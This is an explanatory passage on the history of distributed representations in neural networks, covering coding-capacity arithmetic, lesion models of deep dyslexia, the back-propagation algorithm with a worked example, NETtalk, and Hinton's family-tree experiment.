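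A poor choice of sets brings the binding problem back. The paper's example is a tiny language of three-letter strings that begin with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end either with *g* or with a letter that never completes a word. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. A network with one unit for each letter in each position gives every string its own pattern, yet no weights from those units to a decision unit can separate the words from the non-words, for the same arithmetic reason as with the two dots. The *g* is evidence for a word, but neither of the first two letters is evidence on its own, since *w* begins both *wig* and the non-word *weg*.

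Adding conjunctive units for the pairs *wi* and *le* solves this problem. The decision unit can then receive a weight of 1 from each of these two units and from the *g* unit, and turn on when its total input is above 1.5. *Wig* and *leg* each give a total of 2, while every other string gives at most 1. The pair units are still part of a distributed code, since the *wi* unit would be on for any string that starts with those letters. So a network can solve a problem that depends on combinations without having a unit for every complete item.

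In this example, a local code with one unit for *wig* and one for *leg* would work just as well with no more units. The paper acknowledged that a local code can always be made to work here, but noted that the designer usually cannot know in advance how many features a conjunction should combine. Some simple tasks need no conjunctions, and others need combinations of more than two features. The paper considered it better to find a learning method that discovers suitable units by itself.

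### From spelling to meaning

Knowing what *cat* means does not help anyone guess what *cot* means. Hinton and colleagues chose the task of getting from a word's spelling to its meaning because it looks like the best case for using one unit per word. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so a distributed code seems bound to confuse words that look alike. They noted some exceptions, such as English words beginning with *sn-*, like *sneer* and *snarl*, which often mean something unpleasant to do with the lips or nose. If shared units can handle even this task, they should do better wherever there are more regularities to exploit.

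Their network has three layers. The bottom layer has units for letters in particular positions, and the top layer has units for features of meaning. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, such as all four-letter words that begin with the same two letters. It can be any set that a simple test on the letters can pick out, so "all words that mean *nice*" is not allowed.

Each active middle unit sends input to every feature in the meaning of any word in its set. The unit for a feature turns on only if every active middle unit sends it input. All the features of the presented word turn on, because that word belongs to the set of every active middle unit. The question is how often a wrong feature also turns on by chance.

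Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning contains a given feature, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of middle units that a word activates. A middle unit sends no input to a wrong feature if none of the other w − 1 words in its set has that feature, which has a probability of (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹. The probability that every active middle unit does send input to it is therefore

f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

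If each set contains only one word, the code is local and f is zero. The following table gives values for larger sets. Each word activates u units and each unit responds to w words, so the network stores w/u words per middle unit.

| Middle units active for each word (u) | Words in each unit's set (w) | Words stored per middle unit (w/u) | f when p = 0.2 | f when p = 0.1 | f when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
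| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0048 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.086 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The result depends mostly on p. Sharing quickly produces errors when each feature belongs to one word in five, but many words can share each middle unit when a feature belongs to only one word in a hundred. In the fourth row, for example, if there are 2,000 words and 1,000 features, the average word has ten features. The network would need 1,000 middle units, where a local code would need 2,000, and would turn on about one wrong feature across the entire vocabulary. With only 500 middle units, as in the last row, it would turn on about 160 wrong features for every word, which would swamp the ten correct ones.

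The formula counts only units, but a distributed code can need many more connections than a local one. In the 2,000-word example, a local code needs ten connections from each word unit to the features, or 20,000 in all. A middle unit that serves 200 words must connect to about 870 of the 1,000 features, so the distributed network needs about 870,000 connections. Which code is better depends on whether units or connections are scarcer. Hinton and colleagues had the brain in mind, and their earlier example gave each unit ten thousand connections whether it used them or not.

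They listed the simplifications behind the formula. It assumes that every connection it needs exists. If some are missing, the features need a lower threshold, which lets more wrong features through, although extra middle units can compensate. Each middle unit could instead block the features that none of its words have, and the network could then still work with some blocking connections missing, as long as others remained. Two other simplifications make the distributed code look worse than it is. The formula leaves out adjusting weights to correct frequent errors, and it leaves out connections among the feature units, which can pull a nearly correct pattern towards the familiar meaning it most resembles.

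### Damage and recovery

A simulation with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units tested the effect of these omitted mechanisms. Each of 20 three-letter words turned on three letter units, one for each position. The meanings were random, and each feature had a 0.2 chance of belonging to a given word. The network was a Boltzmann machine, which settled gradually on an answer.

After long training, the simulated network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With as many middle units as words (u = w) and p = 0.2, the formula gives an f of at least 0.04 for any code in which units serve more than one word, which would mean about one wrong feature per word. The trained weights and the connections among meaning units therefore made a large difference. However, the simulation does not demonstrate a saving in units, because 20 middle units are enough to give each of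 the 20 words its own unit. It does show how a distributed code behaves when part of the network is damaged.

Hinton and colleagues removed one middle unit and ran 10,000 tests. The network made 140 errors, spread over several words. A local network with one unit per word would have lost one of the twenty words completely and failed about 500 tests if each word came up equally often. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Without the missing unit, the meaning units received poorer input, and the connections among them then completed the pattern of the wrong word.

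They also added noise to every connection to or from the middle units, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting accuracy was below 99.9% because they made the network respond faster, which gave it less time to settle.) When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. The damaged weights and the weights from that earlier point perform equally well, but the damaged ones are a near-perfect set with added noise, which training can quickly remove.

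The network even got better at words that the retraining left out. Since the meanings were random, learning other words could not have taught it anything about these. But every weight helped store all the words, so removing noise from the weights for some words also removed it for the rest. Hinton and colleagues regarded this spontaneous recovery as a signature of distributed codes, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

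### Deep dyslexia

Substituting one whole word for another also happens in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that some adults develop after brain damage. A patient who sees the word PEACH may say "apricot". This is puzzling if memory has one entry per word, because the patient seems to have found the right entry but cannot say the word. In the network, which has no separate entry for each word, the spelling of PEACH can produce roughly the right meaning, and the connections among the meaning units can then turn it into the exact meaning of APRICOT.

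A simulation with twenty random words gave only a hint of an explanation, and Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published a fuller model in 1991. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, described that model in detail and tested which parts of it mattered. The model addressed the puzzle of why patients who make errors of meaning, such as reading NIGHT as "sleep", nearly always make visual errors too, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". These patients also make mixed errors, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt", more often than chance overlap would explain. Most earlier theories had to assume damage in several places at once to explain this pattern.

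Hinton and Shallice trained a network on 40 short words from five categories, including animals, foods and body parts. The network had 28 letter units, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for hand-chosen features of meaning, such as "found on farms" and "used for recreation". Another 60 "clean-up" units, connected to and from the meaning units, let combinations of features influence one another. Training by back-propagation took about 1,000 passes through the words. They then removed units, removed connections or added noise to weights in different parts of the network. They counted a response only if the resulting meaning was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's.

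Damage anywhere except the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units produced all three kinds of error above chance. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings produced more errors of meaning. The network kept partial knowledge of words that it could no longer produce. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections to the clean-up units, it got 40% of words right and gave no response to the rest. In 92% of the cases without a response, the pattern was still closest to the correct category, compared with 20% expected by chance.

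Their explanation was that the meaning of each word had become an attractor, a stable pattern towards which nearby patterns move. CAT and COT share most of their letters, so their spellings start the meaning units in similar states, and the weights must then move these states apart. The network learns a region around each meaning from which every starting state leads to that meaning, and it shapes these regions so that CAT and COT start in different ones. Damage shifts the borders between regions, so one word's starting state can fall into the region of a word that looks like it. Even damage among the meaning units can therefore produce a visual error.

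Plaut and Shallice identified two main criticisms of this work. It covered only a few of the known symptoms, and it drew general conclusions from one small network with many arbitrary features. For example, one type of damage left 75% of food words intact and at most 34% of the words in any other category, but the effect disappeared when Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy of the network from different starting weights. The test for visual similarity was also loose, since two words needed to share only one letter, and 36% of all pairs did.

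Plaut and Shallice built networks with different layouts, added a stage that pronounced the words, and replaced back-propagation with a variant of the Boltzmann machine. The pattern of errors stayed much the same as long as the network still had working attractors after the point of damage. They also gave concrete words more features than abstract ones. Damage to the direct route from spelling to meaning then made abstract words harder to read, as they are for most patients. Severe damage to the clean-up units reversed this, matching a single known patient who read abstract words better. They concluded that the pattern depended on distributed codes for spelling and meaning, learning that reduces error step by step, attractors, and the richer meanings of concrete words. In this account, a distributed code is necessary but not sufficient for the disorder.

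These studies found that how a network was damaged made little difference, and much later work took this for granted. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, showed that it is not always true. They re-created a model in which Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had found that cutting connections affected all naming, while adding noise to weights affected the names of animals more than those of artefacts. Only one of their two attempts reproduced the result. When they used the training items from an earlier version of the model, cutting connections affected artefacts more than animals. They traced the differences to statistics of the items, such as the number of features that items in each group had. In a model of routine action sequences, four of the five kinds of damage they tried had equivalent effects. A modeller who writes the features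 by hand, as Hinton and Shallice did with their 68, can therefore influence the deficit without intending to.

Plaut and Shallice also acknowledged three patients who do not fit, because they made errors of meaning but few or no visual errors, and noted that some researchers doubt whether a cluster of symptoms across patients can reveal anything about normal reading. Coltheart (2000) argued in *Deep Dyslexia Is Right-Hemisphere Reading* that the disorder reflects extensive reliance on the right hemisphere's own reading system, rather than the output of a damaged system on the left. He was responding to a 1998 brain-imaging study by Cathy Price and colleagues, who believed that their results ruled out a purely right-hemisphere explanation. Plaut and Shallice had earlier cited a patient with many of the symptoms who lost the ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere. They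 also objected that the theory mainly explains where the reading happens, not how it produces these errors. If Coltheart is right, the errors need not come from damage to attractors.

Evidence from people without the disorder avoids this dispute. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) compared a network that turns spellings into meanings with people trying to read degraded words. The network reproduced a paradoxical pattern in the people's errors because of its attractors. This suggests that ordinary adult reading may also involve attractors, though other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

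## How back-propagation finds its own codes

In the earlier example, what the network learned about one ape carried over to the others because someone had given the apes two units in common. McClelland and Rumelhart also wrote out the patterns for their dogs and bagels themselves. Without such help, a network has to form its own patterns on its hidden units. In 1985 and 1986 Hinton, Rumelhart and their colleagues published two methods for this, the Boltzmann machine's learning rule and back-propagation. Back-propagation was much faster and became the standard way to train neural networks.

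### Why hidden units are hard to train

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the eighth chapter of the 1986 book, begins with networks that have no hidden units. Rumelhart and Hinton wrote it with Ronald Williams, a colleague of Rumelhart's in San Diego. Networks without hidden units tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but some tasks need the opposite. In exclusive-or, the task behind the two-dot problem, the output should be on when exactly one of two input units is on. The inputs 00 and 11 have nothing in common, yet they need the same output.

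A network can compute exclusive-or with one hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on. Suppose each input has a weight of 1 to the output unit, the hidden unit has a weight of −2, and the output unit turns on above 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Minsky and Papert had already pointed out that some set of hidden units can always produce the required mapping, but the difficulty was learning the connections.

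The delta rule needs a target for every unit it trains. The task gives none for hidden units, so when the network makes a mistake, any of its weights could be responsible. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski blamed this "credit-assignment" problem for the demise of the perceptron, the family of networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960.

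Rosenblatt's machines had units between input and output. According to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*, he usually wired these units to the input at random, froze the connections and trained only the final layer. He also tried to train both layers, using improvised rules to estimate the errors of the middle units, but had to make the earlier layer learn much more slowly to keep the system stable. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams argued that a perceptron's middle units are not true hidden units because their input connections are fixed by hand. The input therefore completely determines their states, and "they do not learn representations".

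### The algorithm

Back-propagation starts with a forward pass. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get xⱼ and turns the total into an activity yⱼ with the S-shaped function, one layer after another, until the output units have their values. Each unit also has a bias, which is a weight from an imaginary unit that is always on, and which works like an adjustable threshold. The error then compares each output yⱼ with the desired value dⱼ:

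E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

The sum runs over all output units and all training cases. Learning means changing the weights to reduce E, so the network needs to know how E would change if each weight were slightly larger. That quantity is the derivative ∂E/∂w. The backward pass finds it with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the effects along a chain of causes. For one training case, it begins at an output unit:

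∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The factor yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the S-shaped function. The effect of a weight into unit j then depends on the activity of the unit that sends the signal:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

A hidden unit i has no desired value, but it can affect the error only through the units it sends signals to. Its own derivative is therefore the sum of theirs, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

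∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

Once this value is known, the second and third equations also apply to the hidden unit, then to each layer below it, down to the input.

A network with one input unit, two hidden units A and B, one output unit and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. The input is 1 and the target output is 0. The table below gives the starting weights. A's total input is 1, so its activity is 0.731, and B's total input is −1, so its activity is 0.269. The output unit's total input is 2 × 0.731 − 0.269 = 1.193, so its activity is 0.767 and the error is ½ × 0.767² = 0.294.

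For the output unit, ∂E/∂y is 0.767 and the slope is 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.179, so ∂E/∂x is 0.137. Multiplying this by A's weight of 2 gives a ∂E/∂y of 0.274 for A, and multiplying it by B's weight of −1 gives −0.137 for B. Both hidden units have a slope of 0.197, so ∂E/∂x is 0.054 for A and −0.027 for B. The last column shows the weights after subtracting each weight's derivative once.

| Connection | Weight before | ∂E/∂w | Weight after |
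|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 1 | 0.054 | 0.946 |
| Input to B | −1 | −0.027 | −0.973 |
| A to output | 2 | 0.100 | 1.900 |
| B to output | −1 | 0.037 | −1.037 |

With the new weights, the output falls to 0.747 and the error to 0.279. Hidden unit A excites the output unit, which was too active, so A's input weight goes down. Hidden unit B inhibits the output unit, so B's input weight goes up. A's input weight changes twice as much as B's because A's outgoing weight is twice as large. Each hidden unit thus gets an error signal, although the task doesn't specify what either unit should do.

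One could also find these derivatives by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network, but that would take n + 1 runs for a network with n weights. The backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

In the *Nature* paper Rumelhart and colleagues summed the derivatives over all training cases before changing any weight, and added a momentum term:

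Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1)

Here ε sets the step size, t counts the sweeps through the training cases, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous change carries over. If α is 0.9 and the derivative stays the same from sweep to sweep, the steps grow to ten times their original size. If the derivative keeps changing sign, successive steps largely cancel. This helps when the error surface is a long ravine, where, with α at 0, large steps bounce between the walls and small steps move slowly along the floor.

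The weights have to start at small random values, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. The units also need a smooth output function. Rosenblatt's units jumped from off to on at a threshold, so their slope was zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it was infinite, and no useful correction could pass back through them.

The slope of the S-shaped function is largest when a unit is half on and almost zero when the unit is firmly on or off. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this made learning more stable, since weights change most for units that are not yet firmly on or off. But it also makes an output unit that is firmly wrong learn very slowly. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) recommended a different error measure, cross-entropy, for outputs that stand for probabilities, because its derivative cancels the slope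 and leaves only the difference between the actual and desired values.

### Detecting symmetry

The *Nature* paper's simplest demonstration has six input units, each on or off, and one output unit that should be on when the pattern reads the same from both ends. The state of a single input unit gives no evidence of whether the pattern is symmetrical, so the task needs hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues gave the network two of them, and it learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

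In the solution, the weights from mirror-image positions to a hidden unit are equal in size and opposite in sign. Their effects cancel when the pattern is symmetrical, so both hidden units receive a total input of zero from the input units. Their negative biases keep them off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on.

With opposite weights alone, an asymmetrical pattern could also cancel. Training prevented this by making the sizes of the three weights on each side follow the ratio 1:2:4. Like the place values in a binary number, these weights give each of the eight possible half-patterns its own total, so only its mirror image on the other side can balance it. For one hidden unit, the six weights are proportional to 4, −1, 2, −2, 1 and −4. The symmetrical pattern 100001 gives 4 − 4 = 0, while the asymmetrical pattern 100010 gives 4 + 1 = 5. The other hidden unit has the same weights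 with their signs reversed, so any imbalance turns on one of the two units, which then turns the output off.

In the book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they were surprised to find two hidden units were enough for strings of every length they tried, and that this learned solution was much more elegant than those they had considered. The experiment does not test generalisation, though, because the network trained on every possible pattern.

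### Codes for eight items

The encoder problem, also in the chapter, is a purer test of whether a network can invent a code. Eight input units connect to three hidden units, which connect to eight output units. Each input is one-hot, meaning that one unit is on and the rest are off, and the network has to turn on the matching output unit. Everything the output needs to know about the input has to pass through the three hidden units. Back-propagation produced these codes:

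| Active input unit | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three units that are either on or off can form exactly eight patterns, so a person would probably have numbered the eight items in binary. The network did this for items 2 to 5, but it distinguished the other four partly by setting some units half on. In a harder version, four patterns had to pass through a single hidden unit, which settled on activity levels of about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

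The codes in the table are distributed by Hinton's definition, since each hidden unit is active for several items. But the network could not have used a local code, because its three hidden units were too few to give each of the eight items its own unit. The similarity between the codes for items 3 and 4 has no meaning, because the task treats all eight items as equally different from one another.

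The T–C problem is a better test of what the method does when it has a choice. A network has to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and at any of four rotations. Each hidden unit receives input from a patch of three by three squares, and all of them have the same weights. Different runs reached different solutions. In the most local one, a T activated a single hidden unit, at a protruding end, and a C activated none. In another, a T activated five units and a C three. In the most common kind of solution, units were on unless a letter touched their patch. A T turned off 21 of them and a C only 20, because the C is more compact, and the output unit used that difference to tell the letters apart.

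Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that distributed codes were typical, especially in networks with more hidden units than they needed, and that "there is very little tendency for localist representations to develop". They gave no count to support this.

### The slower method

The encoder problem came from Ackley and colleagues, who had used it to test the Boltzmann machine. In that network a unit's total input sets the probability that it is on, and the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. After running for long enough the network reaches a kind of equilibrium, in which each overall state has a fixed probability. Learning compares two situations. In one, the training data fix the states of the visible units, those that are not hidden. In the other, the network runs freely. The weight between units i and j then changes by

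Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is how often both units are on together in the first situation and p′ᵢⱼ how often they are on together in the second. Each connection needs information only about its own two units, yet the rule reduces a measure of the mismatch between the network's behaviour and its environment.

The rule found codes for four items using two hidden units in all 250 tests, after a median of 110 learning cycles. With eight items and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, after a median of 1,570 cycles, and only seven codes in the rest. With 40 items and ten hidden units, the network reached 98.6% accuracy. When Ackley and colleagues gave the four-item network a spare hidden unit, it kept adjusting its codes until every pair differed in at least two units. They took these results as an answer to a standard objection that nobody could see how new distributed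 codes would arise.

But they called the Boltzmann algorithm "very slow". Even the four-item network had to settle sixteen times in every learning cycle. Each time, every free unit had about ten chances to change as the network settled and about ten more while the program collected statistics. Back-propagation needs one forward and one backward pass for each training case. Hinton added in 1989 that the Boltzmann rule uses the difference between two noisy estimates, so short runs give very unreliable corrections. Rumelhart and colleagues did not report how many sweeps their eight-item encoder took, so the encoder results don't allow a direct comparison of speed.

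### NETtalk

Learning to read English aloud was a much larger test. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. English spelling has regularities, but also exceptions such as "have", which does not rhyme with "gave". The network takes in a window of seven letters and outputs the phoneme for the middle one. Each position in the window has 29 input units, for letters, punctuation and word boundaries, or 203 in total. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units that represent stress and features such as the position of the tongue. The network has 18,629 weights, counting the biases.

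NETtalk was first trained on 1,024 words of a child's informal speech. Early in training it gave every vowel the same sound and every consonant the same sound, so its output resembled babbling. After 50 passes through the corpus it got 95% of the phonemes right, and it got 78% right on 439 new words from the same child. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98%. A network without hidden units reached 82%, so the hidden units added only 16 points.

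The 120-unit network, trained on only those 1,000 words, got 77% of phonemes right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through the dictionary. Scores per phoneme overstate how well the network pronounces whole words, because a word is right only if all its phonemes are. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987), a version trained on 16,000 dictionary words got 90% of the phonemes right but only 49% of the words when tested on 1,000 new words.

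Sejnowski and Rosenberg then examined the 80 hidden units. About 20% were highly active for any given letter in its context. This was too many for a local code and too few for what they called a "holographic" one, in which every unit helps represent every item. A few units had a clear function, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped represent more than one regularity.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged each hidden unit's activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, then grouped the pairings by the similarity of these averages. Vowels separated completely from consonants. The vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with entirely different weights but very similar groupings. The two researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job, and they suggested that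 neuroscientists should likewise look for constant properties in groups of cells rather than in single neurons or synapses.

Rosenberg found that the network also arranged the vowels by how far forward and how high the tongue is when a person says them. His version had one output unit for each phoneme, so nobody had supplied these features. He then found that much of the same arrangement is already present in how English spells its vowels, and the network had picked it up from the spelling.

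### What worried the inventors

Back-propagation reduces the error in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and met this problem twice. A network that added two-bit numbers failed about half the time when it had only the two hidden units it needed. When it failed, it gave 3 + 3 as 4, because the units had learned their functions in an order that left one of them without information about the carry. With a third hidden unit it always succeeded. The *Nature* paper attributes this to the extra connections, which add dimensions to the space of possible weights and so provide paths around the barriers that create local minima. The evidence came from small networks, and Rumelhart and colleagues described it as experience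 rather than proof.

Hinton was more worried about speed. In 1989 he estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grows roughly as the cube of the number of weights, so a network ten times larger would take a thousand times as long to train. He called the method inadequate for larger tasks in its current form and expected the biggest improvements to come from dividing networks into modules. Back-propagation is now used to train large language models.

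The *Nature* paper states that back-propagation in its current form is "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Hinton later explained that there was no evidence that synapses can work in reverse, or that neurons can send error signals backwards as well as activity forwards. He recommended treating back-propagation as a demonstration of what learning by gradual error reduction can achieve, whatever method the brain uses.

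### Who invented it

Others had found the backward calculation earlier. Griewank (2012) traced it through several fields in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in 1970 and used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long computation. Gerardi Ostrowski had used it about five years earlier to model chemical processes. Linnainmaa published part of his thesis in English in 1976, but he did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate derivatives, and it drew little attention until the late 1980s.

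Paul Werbos has the earliest claim to back-propagation for neural networks. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, he developed the method in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982, when Rumelhart reinvented it. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently developed similar methods and wrote about them in 1985. In September of that year, Rumelhart and colleagues issued their chapter as a technical report. The *Nature* paper credits Parker and Le Cun but not Werbos. Hinton added Werbos to the list in 1989. The argument over credit revived in 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

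The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) attributes the method's popularity mainly to Rumelhart and his co-authors, who did more than publicize it. In Linnainmaa's problem, every intermediate value is a step in a calculation that someone has already written, so its meaning is fixed before the backward pass begins. In a network with hidden units, the backward pass changes the weights and so determines what the intermediate values come to represent. The *Nature* paper's title refers to learning representations, and its abstract distinguishes the method from earlier ones, such as the perceptron's, by its ability to create useful new features. The paper's two examples were the symmetry network and a network that learned the relationships in two family trees.

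## The family-tree experiment

Hinton used family trees to test whether a network could learn facts about people and, while learning them, form a code for each person. The *Nature* paper describes the experiment briefly, and his 1986 conference paper gives the full account. He later presented the network as an ancestor of today's language models.

### Two matching trees

Each tree has twelve people in three generations. In the English one, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The Italian tree has the same shape but different names, so Colin's counterpart is Alfonso and Victoria's is Lucia.

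Hinton used twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. A fact joins a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Colin, mother, Victoria". The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third. Each tree yields 52 such questions, 104 in all. Later data sets often list 112 facts. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026), which still uses the trees as a benchmark, explains that eight of the questions have two answers, because each grandchild has two aunts and two uncles.

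Many researchers at the time gave each concept a random pattern, which made the mathematics easier. Hinton objected that random patterns throw away the similarities that let learning carry over from one concept to another. He wanted the network to learn the patterns, so he gave each person and each relationship a one-hot input, as in the encoder problem. These inputs included no features such as height or hairiness, which might have revealed a person's sex.

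### From a question to an answer

Activity passes through five layers. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, except that the input units for people and those for relationships connect to separate groups in the second layer.

| Layer | Units | Weights coming in |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for people, 12 for relationships | none |
| Codes for the question | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship | 24 × 6 + 12 × 6 = 216 |
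| Central layer | 12 | 12 × 12 = 144 |
| Code for the answer | 6 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Output | 24 for people | 6 × 24 = 144 |

That makes 576 weights, plus 54 biases. The pressure to find meaningful features comes from the central layer, where twelve units have to handle a hundred facts. The narrow layer of six person units does not force the network to find them, because six units that are either on or off can form 64 patterns, more than enough for 24 arbitrary codes.

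Hinton explained how a central unit could make what he called a micro-inference. Suppose the unit turns on when the person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families. It can then turn on a unit for "old" in the code for the answer. One such unit helps with many facts, including new ones. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to give her a code that includes "old", it will predict that her husband is old too.

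The network can't identify Colin's aunts from a single inference. The answer must be English, female and one generation older than Colin, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. Victoria is his mother, so the network needs another feature to exclude her.

Hinton trained the network by back-propagation on 100 of the 104 facts. He counted an output as perfect if it was above 0.8 where it should be on, or below 0.2 where it should be off, because a unit can reach exactly 1 only with an infinite input. The network needed 573 sweeps through the facts to bring the error close to zero. For the version he analysed, Hinton ran 1,500 sweeps and shrank every weight by 0.2% after each one. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error would shrink to about 5% of its starting size, so the weights still large at the end are the useful ones.

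### What the six person units encode

Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so the total input to each of the six person units is the weight from that input unit plus the bias. The 24 weights into a person unit therefore show how it responds to each of the 24 people. Hinton drew these weights as black and white rectangles, with the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts directly below. Where the two rows match, the unit's response doesn't depend on nationality.

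Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians, and most of the other units ignore that difference. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. Hinton did not label the other three. The inputs and outputs have only one unit for each person and do not encode nationality, generation or branch. The network learned these features because they make the facts easier to express.

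Hinton was surprised at first that none of the six person units encodes sex. He explained that each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is always a woman, for example, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. The network could give the siblings Arthur and Victoria identical codes and still answer every question about them, because the only questions that apply to both are who their father and mother are. Hinton found that one of the six units that encode relationships does nothing but predict the sex of the answer. He expected that adding a relationship such as "spouse", whose answer depends on the sex of the person in the question, would have put more pressure on the person units to encode sex.

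Because most person units ignore nationality, Colin and Alfonso have nearly the same code. Learning about Colin's aunts changes weights that Alfonso's code also uses, just as learning about chimpanzees changed the output for gorillas, but here the network learned the shared units during training instead of being given them. The sharing is visible in the network's errors on all four test questions, where it slightly activated the matching person in the wrong tree.

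Hinton built in one link between the families by using the same input units for relationships in both, so "uncle" is the same signal in English and Italian questions.

### Four questions, two networks

After training, Hinton tested the network on the four questions he had held back. An answer counted as correct only if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. He ran the whole procedure twice, from different random starting weights. One network answered all four correctly and the other three, though the right and wrong outputs were less clearly separated than for the training facts. In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues reported only that the network generalised correctly to the four facts.

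Seven correct answers out of eight is far better than chance, since picking a person at random would be right about 4% of the time. But eight answers give only a rough idea of how well the network generalises. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 47% to nearly 100%. They were probably not independent, because both networks seem to have faced the same four questions.

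The training facts also made the test questions easier. If "Colin, mother" is missing from the training set, "Victoria, son" and "Charlotte, mother" are probably still in it. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) similarly objects that every relationship in the data set has a direction, so a program can fill in missing facts by learning which relationships are the reverse of each other. It also describes 112 facts as too few to test generalisation rigorously, and offers an extended version with 2,240.

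The network could not have found the answers from direct associations. In training, the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer, only with other answers. A method based on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore have learned to avoid the correct answer. The network could use related facts only through the codes it had learned.

Hinton wanted to claim that the training facts implied the missing ones and that the network had extracted what they implied. That would require a theory, valid in any domain, of how to generalise correctly from examples. "Unfortunately, we know of no such theory," he wrote, so he could only show that the method gave sensible results in particular cases.

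cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a re-implementation from 2026, gives weaker results. It used the same layer sizes and held out four randomly chosen facts in each of ten runs. Six of the runs learned all the training facts, and the average score on the held-out facts was 1.9 out of 4, although an answer counted as correct if the most active output was a valid one, which is an easier standard than Hinton's. This is not a close replication. It has a slightly different family tree, with 100 questions, and a different activation function and error measure. It also gives Hinton's own score as two out of four, which is wrong, and so treats 1.9 as a match.

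The project changed the activation function because S-shaped hidden units barely learned in its tests, and it does not explain why Hinton's learned. Hinton's paper gives most of the details needed to test this directly. He used a step size of 0.005 and a momentum of 0.5 for the first 20 sweeps, then raised them to 0.01 and 0.9.

### Rules and matrices on the same trees

In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990), the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan gave the family trees to FOIL, a program that learns logical definitions such as "A is an aunt of B if C is the father of B and A is a sister of C". Quinlan turned each question into 24 statements, one for each person who might be the answer, and marked each statement true or false. FOIL then searched for rules that covered the true statements and left out the false ones.

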